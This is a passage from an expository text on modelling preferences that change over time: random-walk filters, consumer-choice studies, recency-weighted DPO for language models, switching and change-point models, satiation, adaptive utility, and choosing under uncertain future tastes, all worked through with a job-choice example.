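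Maystre and colleagues tested their method on sports results, where the hidden quantity is a competitor's skill, and found that different sports needed different dynamics. They say the method also applies to comparisons that express human preferences. Their results show that it can handle large datasets, but they don't show which kernel is suitable for modelling people's preferences.

The same method works when the adviser has choices instead of ratings. Suppose the worker picks the better-paid job in January. The adviser learns only that $w + \varepsilon$ was below zero, which had a 16% chance under the drift model. The estimate falls from 1.0 to −0.07, with a variance of 0.31, so the adviser learns less than from the rating of −1.0.

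Because choices make the posterior skewed, Maystre and colleagues replace each choice with an artificial rating that has nearly the same effect. Here, one version of their method would use a rating of −0.90 with a noise variance of 0.55. The ordinary filter can then process the artificial ratings, and the algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until they settle. Each round takes time proportional to the number of observations.

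If people rank many options at once, the adviser can model the drift of the whole ranking. In *Time Varying Rankings with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, Asfaw, Vitelli and colleagues make each period's hidden ranking more probable the closer it is to the previous one. They measure distance by adding up how many places each item has moved. They tested the model on the mathematics results of 18 school students, so the paper shows how to fit a changing ranking but does not provide evidence about preferences.

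### Evidence from shoppers

Most advisers will have too few answers from one person to estimate drift, so it helps to model many people together. Lachaab, Ansari and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling preference evolution in discrete choice models*, did this with 5,781 purchases by 300 American households, who chose among four brands of a household product over 91 months. They wrote household $h$'s taste weights at time $t$ as

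$$\beta_{ht} = \mu_t + b_h, \qquad \mu_t = \Phi\mu_{t-1} + \theta + \varepsilon_t.$$

The population average $\mu_t$ changes over time, while $b_h$ is household $h$'s fixed difference from that average. Setting $\Phi$ to the identity matrix and $\theta$ to zero gives a random walk.

The comparison used log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the data and penalises unnecessary complexity. The random-walk model scored −4,529, compared with −4,839 for a model with constant tastes that differed between households. The gap is equivalent to making each purchase about 5.5% more probable on average. Allowing households to differ had a much larger effect, since a model with neither differences nor drift scored −7,314. Other forms of drift scored between −4,560 and −4,613, so the data supported change over time more clearly than they supported a random walk specifically.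 All the scores come from the purchases used to fit the models, so they don't measure how well the models would predict later purchases.

The average price coefficient moved from about −0.05 to −0.18, so households became more sensitive to price. More consistent choices could not easily explain this, because they would also have enlarged the promotion coefficient, which stayed roughly stable. Lachaab and colleagues suggest that frequent promotions may have lowered the price people thought normal, which would be a change in beliefs or context rather than in what households fundamentally wanted.

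Their model also forces every household to follow the same trend. If the average worker's $w$ falls by 0.5, the model lowers this worker's $w$ by 0.5 too, whatever her circumstances. In *Modeling Dynamic Heterogeneity Using Gaussian Processes*, Dew, Ansari and Li removed this restriction by giving each person a separate Gaussian process centred on the population trend. They analysed purchases in six grocery categories from 2006 to 2011, with 912 to 1,552 people per category, and held out the last four months to test predictions.

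Giving each person their own preference trajectory improved nearly every measure of fit and forecasting with all four models of the population trend. The gains were mostly small, only a few hundredths on measures such as the share of actual choices correctly identified. The effect on estimated price sensitivity was sometimes larger. Models that kept the differences between people fixed over time underestimated price sensitivity by an average of 3% for crisps and 17% for coffee.

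The fitted kernels also indicate how long personal tastes last. At the average estimated rate of change, a person's difference from the population trend has a correlation of about 0.95 with its value one year later and 0.71 three years later. These brand and price tastes therefore change faster than the broad values in the Dutch surveys. But the period included a recession, and a household that loses income may become more sensitive to price without any change in its utility function.

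Drift can also occur within a single questionnaire. *Evolutionary Preference/Utility Functions* (DeSarbo, Fong and colleagues, 2005) applied a Bayesian state-space model to students' repeated evaluations of apartments to detect changes due to learning or fatigue. *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity* (Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo, 2005) modelled individual differences around a changing average and reported benefits over static models. The second paper used simulated data, so its results show that the method can recover changes the researchers put in, but not that real respondents change in those ways.

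Liechty and colleagues gave each simulated person 27 products to rate and created three kinds of change. Tired respondents became more erratic in the second half, learners converged on their true taste weights, and others suddenly stopped using a feature. Their results showed that question order matters when tastes drift. If every worker rates jobs with long commutes last, the adviser can't tell a dislike of commuting from a change during the questionnaire. Giving different workers different orders helps separate the two.

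### Training language models on old preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. As Keswani and colleagues point out, both DPO and the older method of training a separate reward model assume that preferences are stable.

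Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed an early version of DPO that gives recent choices more weight. For a prompt $x_i$, a preferred response $a_i$ and a rejected response $a_i'$, recorded at time $t_i$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(h(x_i, a_i, a_i')\big).$$

Here $T$ is the present and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The quantity $h$ measures the change in the preferred response's log-probability from training, relative to a reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO.

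Son and colleagues don't assume a random walk. They assume only that the total distance the preference parameters move over the period is at most some known amount $B_T$, which allows sudden changes as well as gradual ones. With $d$ parameters, their theory recommends

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}.$$

In their artificial test, eight parameters move a total distance $B_T$ of about 3.1 over 100 periods, so the formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$. In practice, $B_T$ isn't known beforehand. They also prove a bound on the expected loss from using the trained model instead of the best one. With $n$ choices, the bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences are stable, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times.

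They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on data with simulated drift. In one experiment, the preferences moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for unweighted methods. Adding each choice's date to the prompt gave no meaningful improvement.

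In another experiment, one automated judge supplied the early preferences and a different judge supplied the later ones. In the tests with sudden changes, the weighted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the change was strong and recent, because the method gives recent data more weight. If the change comes at period 81 of 100, only 20% of the data reflect the new preferences, but $\gamma = 0.95$ gives those data about 65% of the total weight. Without drift, the weighted method did as well as ordinary DPO.

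These experiments show that recency weighting works when the drift is large and the developer chooses a suitable $\gamma$. For one dataset, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. None of the experiments followed real people whose preferences changed.

Later work has paid more attention to individual users. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) tested language models on long conversation histories in which a user's profile changes. The models, since replaced by newer ones, were better at recalling how a preference had changed than at using the latest preference in a response. Storing a user's history is therefore not enough to keep responses up to date.

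*SPRInG* (2026) updates a personalised model selectively as new data arrive and retrieves relevant parts of the user's history, because preferences drift gradually and the data are noisy. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by inferring what a person wants from examples placed in the model's input. It also uses response times, which carry information about the strength of a preference and so could help with the earlier problem that choices alone do not determine the size of $w$.

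*HyperTrace* (2026) is closer to the filter. It keeps a weighted set of hypotheses about the user in ordinary language, such as that the user prefers concise technical detail. After the user picks a response, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the choice well. For example, if two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the choice had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.3 under the second, Bayes' rule would change their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Hypotheses in words can represent preferences that are hard to express as a list of numbers, but the updates depend on how accurately a language model judges what each hypothesis implies.

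Suitable data remain scarce for all these methods. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people may judge a response differently after acting on it than they did at first, and calls for data that follow users over time. But such data would mix drift with the effects of new information, because users learn whether the advice worked.

### Checking the model

The best general test of a drift model is to predict each answer from earlier answers only. If the adviser holds out answers at random, the model can use what the worker said in February and April to estimate her taste in March, which is much easier than forecasting. Before each answer, the filter predicts it with mean $m$ and variance $M + r$, and the adviser can score the model by the log probability density the model assigned to the actual answer.

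For the January rating of −1.0, both models predicted a mean of 1.0, with a variance of 1.0 under the drift model and 0.5 under the fixed-taste model. The rating's density was about five times higher under the drift model. An adviser who had thought the two models equally likely should now give drift a probability of about 84%, and one who had given it 10% should now give it about 37%. One surprising answer is rarely enough to choose a model, so the adviser should add up each model's scores over many answers and workers.

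The forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that 90% intervals contain about 90% of later answers. When the answers are choices, workers should pick the shorter hours about 70% of the time when the model gives that choice a 70% chance. If $q$ is too low, the intervals are too narrow and the model makes several errors in a row in the same direction, because the estimate lags behind the worker's taste. In the example with 30 monthly answers, if an adviser wrongly assumed a fixed taste, the 90% intervals would contain only about 68% of next answers.

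Setting $q$ too high is harder to detect. The estimate then moves too far after each answer, so an error in one direction tends to be followed by one in the other. If the worker's taste is fixed and the adviser uses the drift filter, successive errors have a correlation of about −0.17, and the 90% intervals contain about 93% of answers. The adviser would need roughly 140 forecasts to detect the correlation and 400 to detect the excess coverage, so both checks require data from many workers.

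Errors that are too large but show no pattern over time suggest that $r$, rather than $q$, is too low. Raising $q$ instead would widen the intervals but also make the adviser discard old answers that are still accurate.

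## Modelling sudden change, change through experience and the discovery of one's own tastes

A random walk with the right drift variance can still misdescribe how a taste changes. With $q = 0.05$ a month, the worker's $w$ typically moves by about 0.22 in a month, so a fall from 2 to −2 in one month would be 18 standard deviations. A religious conversion can reverse someone's priorities that quickly. A filter with the long-run gain of one third would then need two monthly answers to get the sign of her taste right and six to come within 0.4 of it, even if the answers contained no noise. The adviser could raise $q$ to speed this up, but would then overreact to careless answers in the years without a sudden change.

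Parenthood can change a person's tastes just as abruptly, but the adviser usually knows the date in advance. The adviser should become much less certain about the parent's tastes when the child is born, whereas a random walk adds the same uncertainty every month. A random walk also models satiation poorly. Someone who is tired of strawberry yoghurt will probably like it again after a few weeks of eating something else, but a random walk's best forecast is that they will stay as tired of it as they are today.

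### Jumps between a few tastes

A hidden Markov model suits tastes that jump between a small number of states. Suppose a worker is always in one of two states, a time state with $w = 2$ or a money state with $w = -2$, and has a 1% chance of switching each month. The transition matrix lists these chances, with a row for this month's state and a column for next month's:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

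The adviser sees only her answers. If $p_{t-1}(i)$ is the probability that she was in state $i$ last month, and $P(y_t \mid j)$ is the probability of her new answer if she is now in state $j$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(j) \propto P(y_t \mid j) \sum_i p_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Say the adviser is 95% sure in March that she is in the time state. Ten months of possible switching reduce this to 87%. In January she picks the better-paid job, which under the logistic rule has a probability of 0.12 in the time state and 0.88 in the money state. The probability that she is now in the money state is

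$$\frac{0.132 \times 0.881}{0.132 \times 0.881 + 0.868 \times 0.119} \approx 0.53.$$

An adviser who ruled out switching would have put this probability at 28%. Suppose the adviser who allows for switching asks again, and any error in her second answer is independent of the first. If she chooses the better pay again, the probability rises to 89%, and if she chooses the shorter hours, it falls back to 13%.

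The expected value of $w$ after her first January choice is −0.12. In the random-walk example, the estimate after the same choice was similar, −0.07, but there she was probably close to indifferent. Here she certainly has a strong preference, but the adviser doesn't know in which direction. A question that revealed her preference would therefore be worth about 0.94 in utility, compared with about 0.19 under the random walk.

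The earlier method of plotting average squared differences against the gap between answers cannot detect jumps. In the switching model, the average squared change in $w$ over $g$ months, leaving out noise, is $8(1 - 0.98^g)$. Mean-reverting drift with $\phi = 0.98$ and the same long-run variance gives the same curve. But after ten months, 91% of workers in the switching model are in their original state and 9% have moved by 4. Under mean reversion, nearly everyone has moved a little, typically by about 1.2. The adviser should therefore look at the spread of individual changes as well as their average.

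The adviser can't estimate how often switches happen from one worker, because at 1% a month she switches about once in eight years. Following 200 workers for ten months would give about 20 switches. The adviser also has to choose the number of states, and a switch between them may not be a change of taste. For example, *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* (Terui, Hasegawa and Allenby, 2015) cites a model by Duncan Fong and Wayne DeSarbo in which tired consumers enter a passive state of responding.

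### Jumps at an unknown date

A convert may adopt a taste that the adviser did not list beforehand. In a change-point model, which needs no such list, her taste stays constant until some unknown date, then takes a new value drawn from a wide distribution. For each possible date, the adviser calculates the probability of the answers before it, assuming they share one taste, and does the same for the answers after it. The adviser then multiplies the two results by each other and by the prior probability of a change on that date.

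Suppose a person's six monthly ratings of something are 1.2, 0.6, 1.0, −0.2, −1.1 and −0.9, with a noise variance of 0.3. Her tastes before and after a change are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the prior chance of a change is 2% a month. If at most one change is allowed, the probability that her taste never changed is 15%. The probability that it changed between the third and fourth ratings is 58%, and the probability that it changed between the fourth and fifth is 25%. Both dates are plausible because the fourth rating lies between the earlier ratings and the later ones.

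The adviser's estimate of her current taste is then −0.65, because most of the probability is on accounts that exclude the first three answers. The drift filter gives −0.34 and a plain average gives 0.10. If the adviser also knows that she had a child between the third and fourth ratings, and thinks such an event has a 20% chance of changing her taste, the probability of a change at that point rises from 58% to 94%.

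The model's weakness is that it treats every change as complete. If her taste slides gradually from 1 to −1, the model will put a break somewhere in the middle, and the adviser will discard answers that were only partly out of date.

### Satiation

Terui and colleagues model changes that build up through consumption. A shopper who buys quantities $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of different varieties and has $z$ left to spend elsewhere gets utility

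$$U = \sum_j \frac{\psi_j}{\gamma_j}\ln(\gamma_j x_j + 1) + \ln z.$$

Here $\psi_j$ is how much the shopper wants the first bit of variety $j$, and $\gamma_j$ controls how quickly the utility from each extra bit shrinks. If both are 1, the first packet adds 0.69 to utility and the second adds 0.41. This part of the model covers getting tired of a variety within a single purchase.

A second part covers change between purchases. A pair of numbers $g_t$ describes which varieties the shopper currently favours, and a hidden satiation level $s_t$ decides whether it changes:

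$$g_t = \begin{cases} \beta s_{t-1} + \omega_t & \text{if } s_{t-1} \ge 0, \\ g_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\omega_t$ is random. Below the threshold, preferences stay as they were. Above it, the shopper forms new preferences that depend on how satiated they are and not on what they favoured before.

In the job example, a worker on a four-day week might enjoy her free day for five months while slowly growing bored, and then suddenly want to be back at work. Her answer changes from $w = 1$ to $w = -1$ although nothing happened that week. If a few busy months make her value free time again, she will want the shorter hours back, so a permanent move to the better-paid job could be a mistake. A job whose hours vary over the year might suit her better than either offer.

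The first dataset came from an experiment with 101 American students. Each had $2 a week for seven weeks to spend on eight varieties of corn chips, and kept whatever they didn't spend. The second contained yoghurt purchases by 127 households, who chose among five flavours. The table compares four of the models. The first column of results is a measure of fit that penalises complexity (lower is better), and the second is the log marginal likelihood (higher is better).

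| Model | Chips: penalised fit | Yoghurt: log marginal likelihood | Yoghurt: forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed preferences | 11,068 | −2,668 | 101.94 |
| random walk | 8,649 | −1,838 | 96.92 |
| random walk, only above the threshold | 8,435 | −1,698 | 96.85 |
| new preferences, only above the threshold | 8,170 | −1,627 | 90.11 |

The last model did best on every measure, but a random walk achieved about four fifths of its improvement in fit over fixed preferences in both datasets. Adding the threshold reduced the forecast error by only 7% compared with the random walk, and two other threshold models forecast worse than fixed preferences did. Terui and colleagues could not run this forecasting test on the chips data because too many students dropped out towards the end.

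The estimates also don't fit well with long stable periods and rare breaks, because the average student's probability of being above the threshold was 0.79, meaning that preferences changed on most shopping occasions. The satiation level is also a hidden random walk inferred from the purchases rather than a count of what each student had eaten, so it could reflect anything that changes slowly, such as the weather or the approach of exams.

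The models do have different practical implications. Terui and colleagues calculated how much money would compensate a student for losing one variety. For variety A, the average compensation was $0.08 in the model with fixed preferences and $0.48 in the model with changing ones. The fixed model averages a student's tastes over all the weeks, which makes the varieties look like closer substitutes than they were in any single week.

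### Finding out what one likes

The worker who tried a four-day week and found it dull may have had the same preferences all along. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities, but not their utilities, when they learn something. In their alternative, introduced in the 1970s, a person has a fixed utility function but doesn't know what it is, and learns about it by trying things.

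Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, represents the unknown part of a person's utility by a parameter $\theta$, the person's "state of mind". The adaptive utility of an option is its expected utility averaged over the possible states. The adviser's rule for a utility distribution takes the same average, but here the worker herself is uncertain, and she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each experience. For a single choice, she should take the option with the highest average. In a series of choices, the best first choice may be an option with a lower average.

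Suppose she chooses a job for this year and chooses again next year. She knows what the better-paid job is like, and its utility is 0 each year. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she would love the free time ($w = 3$) and a 70% chance that she would dislike it ($w = -2$). The shorter-hours job's expected utility is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.5, so for a single year she should take the better-paid job.

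If she takes the shorter hours this year, she finds out which it is. She can then stay if she loves the job and leave if she doesn't, and her expected total is

$$-0.5 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.4,$$

which is better than the 0 she gets from two years in the better-paid job. With one year to plan for, she needs at least a 40% chance of loving free time before she should try it. With two years, 25% is enough. The argument depends on being able to leave, and if leaving costs more than about 0.57 in utility, the trial is no longer worthwhile. She should also look for a cheaper way to learn, such as a fortnight of unpaid leave.

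In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe such trials as investments whose return is information, and note that larger early investments reveal the utility function sooner. Learning therefore leads to different predictions from drift. A person who is learning should experiment most at the beginning, when she has the most time to use the results, and then settle down. Her preferences for a job should change when she experiences that job or something like it, not merely because a year has passed. She should not go back to a job she has tried and clearly disliked.

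Drift also means that what she learns can go out of date. If there is a 20% chance that her taste will switch between the two values by next year, the expected total from trying the shorter hours first falls from 0.4 to 0.1. At 30%, it is negative, so she should not start with the trial. An adviser who wrongly treats discovery as drift will therefore recommend too few trials and keep asking people about tastes they have already settled.

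Houlding reports one test with real shoppers, in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 households. A model in which shoppers tried new brands partly to learn about them described the purchases slightly better than one in which shoppers always bought whatever seemed best at the time. The small difference is not surprising for detergent, since a shopper can't lose much by choosing the wrong brand. The test is also more about learning a product's qualities, such as whether it fades colours, than about learning one's own tastes.

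Houlding thinks Cyert and DeGroot claimed too much for their theory. They offered it as an explanation of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that no fixed utility function can produce, but Houlding objects that this would work only if people learned about their preferences just from being offered the gambles. Houlding also attributes fashions more to real changes in utility than to people discovering what they had always liked.

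Houlding's main addition is a foundation for comparing utilities across tastes. The calculation above weighs a gain of 3 under one possible taste against a loss of 2 under another, which requires a common scale. Houlding defines utilities as comparable when the worker can choose between hypothetical gambles whose outcomes pair a job with a taste, such as "the short-hours job as someone who loves free time". He argues that this removes the need for Boutilier's assumption that every possible utility function has the same best and worst outcomes. But nobody can offer the worker such a gamble, and some philosophers doubt that she could assign utilities to a life she has not lived.

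### Carrying one change through to the rest

So far each model has concerned a single taste weight, but a real change usually affects several preferences at once. Richard Bradley's preference kinematics, whose simplest formula appeared earlier, handles this for changes that come with changes in belief too. Grüne-Yanoff gives the general rule as

$$v^*(X) = \sum_i \big[v(XA_i) + v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,p^*(A_i \mid X),$$

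where $v(XA_i)$ is the old desirability of $X$ and $A_i$ together and the stars mark the new values. Suppose $X$ is taking the shorter-hours job, and the worker comes to value short hours 2 less than before while also lowering her estimate of a kept promise from 0.9 to 0.6. The job's value becomes 0.6 × (1 − 2) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8.

The rule requires what Bradley calls rigidity, which means that her ranking of jobs with short hours must stay the same. That is reasonable if she has only become less keen on free time. But if she has had a child and now ranks short-hours jobs by how close they are to a nursery, the adviser has to divide the outcomes more finely before using the rule.

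Sven Ove Hansson's rival model uses no numbers. It lists the person's pairwise preferences, adds the new one, and changes as few of the others as consistency allows. When the worker comes to prefer the better pay to the shorter hours, the model therefore rules out a complete reversal of her March ranking but allows the two smaller revisions described earlier.

Grüne-Yanoff mainly objects that Bradley's model gives no answer in this case. The formula takes the new desirability of each job as an input, but the worker has told the adviser about only one comparison. Someone who changes their mind about two dishes on a menu of 23 would have to supply new numbers for the whole menu before using the model. Grüne-Yanoff tried adding a rule that keeps the new numbers as close as possible to the old ones, but the result depends on how one measures closeness. If one adds up the sizes of the changes,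 all three of the worker's possible new rankings are equally close to the old one. Counting how many jobs get a new number doesn't work well with longer lists, because moving a job from first place to last counts as one change even if it reverses a dozen comparisons.

Assigning a utility to each option can also obscure gaps in her preferences. She may have compared the shorter hours and the better pay with her present job, but never with each other. Hansson's model can leave that comparison blank, so she has less to revise if she later changes her mind. A utility function always fills it in, and the resulting preference is as firm in the model as one she has thought about.

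Hansson's model contains no probabilities or strengths of preference, so an adviser can't use it to weigh an employer's unreliable promise. It also can't easily express a rule that one preference must change if another does. For example, if the shorter-hours job and her present job are in the same industry, and she no longer likes that industry, she has a reason to revise how she ranks each of them against the better-paid job.

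A utility distribution avoids much of this dispute. Suppose the three jobs had utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in March, and each has since changed independently with a variance of 1. Given only that the better-paid job is now above the shorter-hours one, each of the two smaller revisions has a probability of about 40%, and the complete reversal about 20%. Conservatism then follows because large changes are less likely than small ones. The adviser can represent a shared cause, such as a dislike of the industry, by making the changes correlated. However, the adviser must estimate the variances and correlations, which neither philosopher's model requires.

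### Changes in which features matter

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness. They find it implausible that these people simply learned new facts. In their model, each option has a position on many dimensions, but only some dimensions motivate the person at a given time. If $S$ is the set of motivating dimensions, the utility of an option is

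$$u_S(x) = \sum_{j \in S} v_j(x_j).$$

The functions $v_j$ never change, so all change comes from dimensions entering or leaving $S$.

Suppose pay and hours motivate the worker in March, so $w = 3 - 2 = 1$. She has always known that the better-paid job carries more prestige, but it has not mattered to her. After a year among colleagues who compare job titles, prestige enters $S$. If the extra prestige is worth 2, $w$ falls to −1, although she values an hour and a pound as before. If she later moves to a town where nobody has heard of either employer, prestige may stop motivating her and $w$ may return to 1.

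Dietrich and List derive the formula from two conditions. First, she must be indifferent between options that are the same on every dimension in $S$. Second, if every possible addition to $S$ would change her preference between two options, those options must differ on at least one dimension outside $S$. When at least three dimensions can motivate her, these conditions hold exactly when the additive formula represents her preferences for every possible $S$. With ten dimensions, the formula needs only ten functions to cover all 1,024 possible sets.

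The adviser can also test the formula, because it implies that if prestige lowers $w$ by 2 when pay and hours both matter, prestige must also lower $w$ by 2 when only pay matters. An adviser could combine the formula with the hidden Markov model by treating $S$ as the hidden state and using the formula to calculate the taste weight for each state.

Defenders of fixed tastes could say that the colleagues taught her something about prestige. Dietrich and List reply that dimensions can also stop mattering. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring how a policy affects the poor while remembering everything about poverty. Ordinary Bayesian learning has no equivalent of this loss. An account based on information could describe the case by adding facts for the person to have beliefs about, but Dietrich and List consider the result unnatural.

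Dietrich and List deliberately leave open what brings a dimension into $S$ and when this happens. Without separate evidence about what motivates her, such as which features she mentions or looks up, the adviser could explain any reversal by saying that a new dimension now matters. The model also treats each dimension as either mattering or not, which suits the plane crash better than a worker who gradually comes to care less about her afternoons.

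### Utility that responds to surprise

Changing tastes can help a person who has false beliefs. In 1984 the political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod simulated a manager with a mistaken model of the world. When results surprised the manager, its utility function changed, and it did better than a manager with a fixed utility function. *Coping with complexity*, a later paper that re-implements the simulation, explains that the change in motivation helps because the manager's beliefs are wrong or incomplete.

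An invented version of the job example shows how this could work. The rest the worker gets from each weekly hour off is worth 0.3 to her, but she believes it is worth 0.15. She values the ten hours off at 1.5, less than the 2 she gets from the extra pay, so she plans to take the better-paid job. Then her employer puts everyone on short hours for a month, and she feels much better than she expected. She doesn't work out why, but she comes to value free time for its own sake, at 0.1 an hour. She now values the ten hours at 2.5, so she takes the job with shorter hours, which by her original standard is worth 1 more to her than the better-paid one.

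She would have done equally well by correcting her belief about rest, so the example doesn't show that changing one's tastes is better than learning. Changing tastes matters when the world is too complicated for her to find the mistake. It can also do harm. If she felt better only because the month was sunny, and rest really is worth 0.15 an hour, her new taste leads her to a job that is 0.5 worse by the original standard.

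Cohen and Axelrod's simulation has similar limits. It shows that an agent with false beliefs can gain from a changing utility function, which refutes the idea that stable preferences always serve a person best, but it isn't evidence that people's tastes respond to surprise in this way. In the re-implementation, the manager whose utility function changed did better from many starting points, but some settings gave implausible results, so the advantage depends on the details of the rule and the environment.

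## Choosing now when future preferences are uncertain

After the worker's January answer, the drift filter gives her taste weight a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.21, so she probably prefers the better-paid job. But she may be in the job for years, and her taste can keep changing after she signs. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, described this problem for long-range planning. His example was American energy policy, which people judged by different criteria in 1973 than in 1953 because they had come to care more about the environment. Planners in 1953 could not have predicted the size of this change, but Witsenhausen argued that they should have allowed for the possibility.

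### Planning as if preferences were permanent

Witsenhausen imagines a committee that meets at dates $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$. At each date it has beliefs $P_t$ about how the world works and a utility function $U_t$ for complete histories, which cover what has already happened as well as what is still to come. A policy $\gamma$ is a rule for what to do in each situation that might arise. If $h$ is the history that results from the policy, the committee at date $t$ gives it the value

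$$V_t(\gamma) = E_{P_t}[U_t(h)].$$

If the committee's preferences follow a random process, so does $V_t(\gamma)$, and each policy has a random sequence of values instead of a single number. There is no agreed way to rank such sequences. The committee could add up the values across dates, but Witsenhausen considers this arbitrary, partly because the sum depends on how each date's utilities are scaled.

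Witsenhausen thought that most committees in practice never define an overall ranking. At each meeting, they assume that their current preferences will never change, find the best policy on that assumption, and carry out its first step. At the next meeting, they do the same with whatever preferences they have by then. He called this procedure assumed permanence. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to model how preferences change.

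Its disadvantage is that an early step may be expensive to undo. If the worker had moved to a cheaper town in March, expecting to live on the lower pay, she might have had to pay to move back in January. Witsenhausen noticed that decision makers sometimes reject the plan that best fits their present preferences and choose one that leaves more room for adjustment. He thought they were intuitively recognising the same problem.

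### Judging by hindsight

His alternative, the hindsight criterion, is to choose the policy with the highest expected $V_T$, the value the committee will give it at the end. This requires at least a rough model of how preferences change. Under this criterion, assumed permanence is an approximation that treats today's preferences as a certain forecast of the final ones.

If the worker's taste follows a random walk, the hindsight criterion makes the adviser less confident about the better-paid job but never favours committing to the other one. Under the mean-reverting model, the forecast for ten months later is about +0.06, so the criterion would slightly favour the job with shorter hours, although she probably prefers the better-paid one today.

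Witsenhausen justifies letting the final preferences decide by assuming that the committee is trying to do the right thing, knows only imperfectly what that is, and learns more from experience. He admits that this is optimistic, and that historians would accept at most a slight improvement over time among much larger fluctuations. The assumption is plausible for the worker if her later taste comes from knowing what each job is like, but less so if it comes from listening to her colleagues talk about salaries.

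The criterion also avoids adding values from different dates, but it still averages over the utility functions the committee might end up with, so those functions must be on a common scale.

When the end is very far away, or there isn't one, Witsenhausen suggests limited look-ahead. At each date $t$, the committee maximises the expected value of $V_{t+\Delta}$ and carries out the first step. Setting $\Delta = 0$ gives assumed permanence. A larger $\Delta$ is less short-sighted but relies on a less certain forecast. Under the random walk, the chance that the worker prefers the better pay is 81% now, 68% in ten months and 59% in five years, so forecasts of her preferences in the distant future are of little use to the adviser.

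How far ahead to look can vary, and a government might look as far as the next election. If preferences follow a cycle, the committee can combine its expected judgements from several dates. For example, if a worker values free time more in June than in January, an adviser should consider the worker's preferences in both months.

### Paying to keep both jobs open

Suppose taking the job the worker will prefer in ten months is worth 10 and taking the other is worth 0. She can also do temporary work while both employers hold their offers, then take whichever job she prefers. Waiting reduces the value by 3, so this option is worth 7.

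An adviser who assumes her preferences won't change uses the January estimate, which gives a probability of 0.81 that she prefers the better-paid job. Committing to that job is then worth 8.1, more than keeping both jobs open.

But the payoffs depend on what she will prefer in ten months. Drift adds 10 × 0.05 to the variance, which raises it to 0.71 and lowers the probability to 0.68. Committing is therefore worth only 6.8, and she should pay to keep both jobs open.

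The advantage is small and depends on the drift variance $q$. Keeping both options open is better only if the probability is below 0.70, which requires $q$ above about 0.037 a month. The adviser's estimate of 0.05 had a standard error of 0.013, so the true value could easily fall on either side of this threshold. With the lower drift rate suggested by research on values, 0.14 a year, committing would be worth 7.6.

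These payoffs also require a common scale for comparing her possible future preferences. The wrong job is equally bad whether she ends up wanting time or money, and however strongly she wants it.

### What a ranking of menus can reveal

The worker's willingness to pay for flexibility is evidence about how uncertain she is. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies how people rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will choose later. If the worker knew what she would want, a menu with both jobs would be as good as a menu with only the job she would take. If she is unsure, the menu with both may be better than either job alone.

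Kreps proved that, with finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking of menus can be represented by uncertainty about future tastes exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding some options doesn't improve a menu, adding them doesn't improve any larger menu that contains the original one. For example, if adding a job with long hours and low pay doesn't improve a menu with a better-paid job, it must not improve that menu after a job with shorter hours is added.

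Under these conditions, the worker ranks menus as if each menu $A$ had the value

$$V(A) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s),$$

where $s$ is a possible future taste, $\pi(s)$ is its probability, and $u(x,s)$ is the utility of option $x$ to someone with that taste. The maximum is inside the sum because she will know her taste before she chooses.

An adviser cannot tell from her ranking of the menus whether she thinks a future taste is likely or thinks satisfying it would matter a lot. Suppose she has a 68% chance of wanting pay and a 32% chance of wanting time, and gains 10 from the right job and nothing from the wrong one. The better-paid job alone is worth 6.8, the shorter-hours job alone is worth 3.2, and the menu with both is worth 10. These values, and so her ranking, are the same if each taste has a 50% chance and the right job is worth 13.6 to her if she wants pay and 6.4 if she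 wants time.

Kreps's ranking of menus doesn't determine a unique list of possible tastes either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained a unique list by considering menus of lotteries. They also note that Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies, so someone who likes large menus may be worried about events she can't describe rather than any particular change of taste.

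Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tried to separate beliefs from tastes by letting the ranking of menus depend on news. The published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), uses the formula

$$V(g) = \sum_i \varphi(i)\left[\int \max_{\alpha \in g(i)} U_s(\alpha)\,d\mu_i(s)\right].$$

Here $\varphi(i)$ is the probability of news $i$, $g(i)$ is the menu the person gets after that news, and $\mu_i$ gives the probability of each taste after that news. The news can change the menu and the probabilities of the tastes, but not the utility function $U_s$ for each taste.

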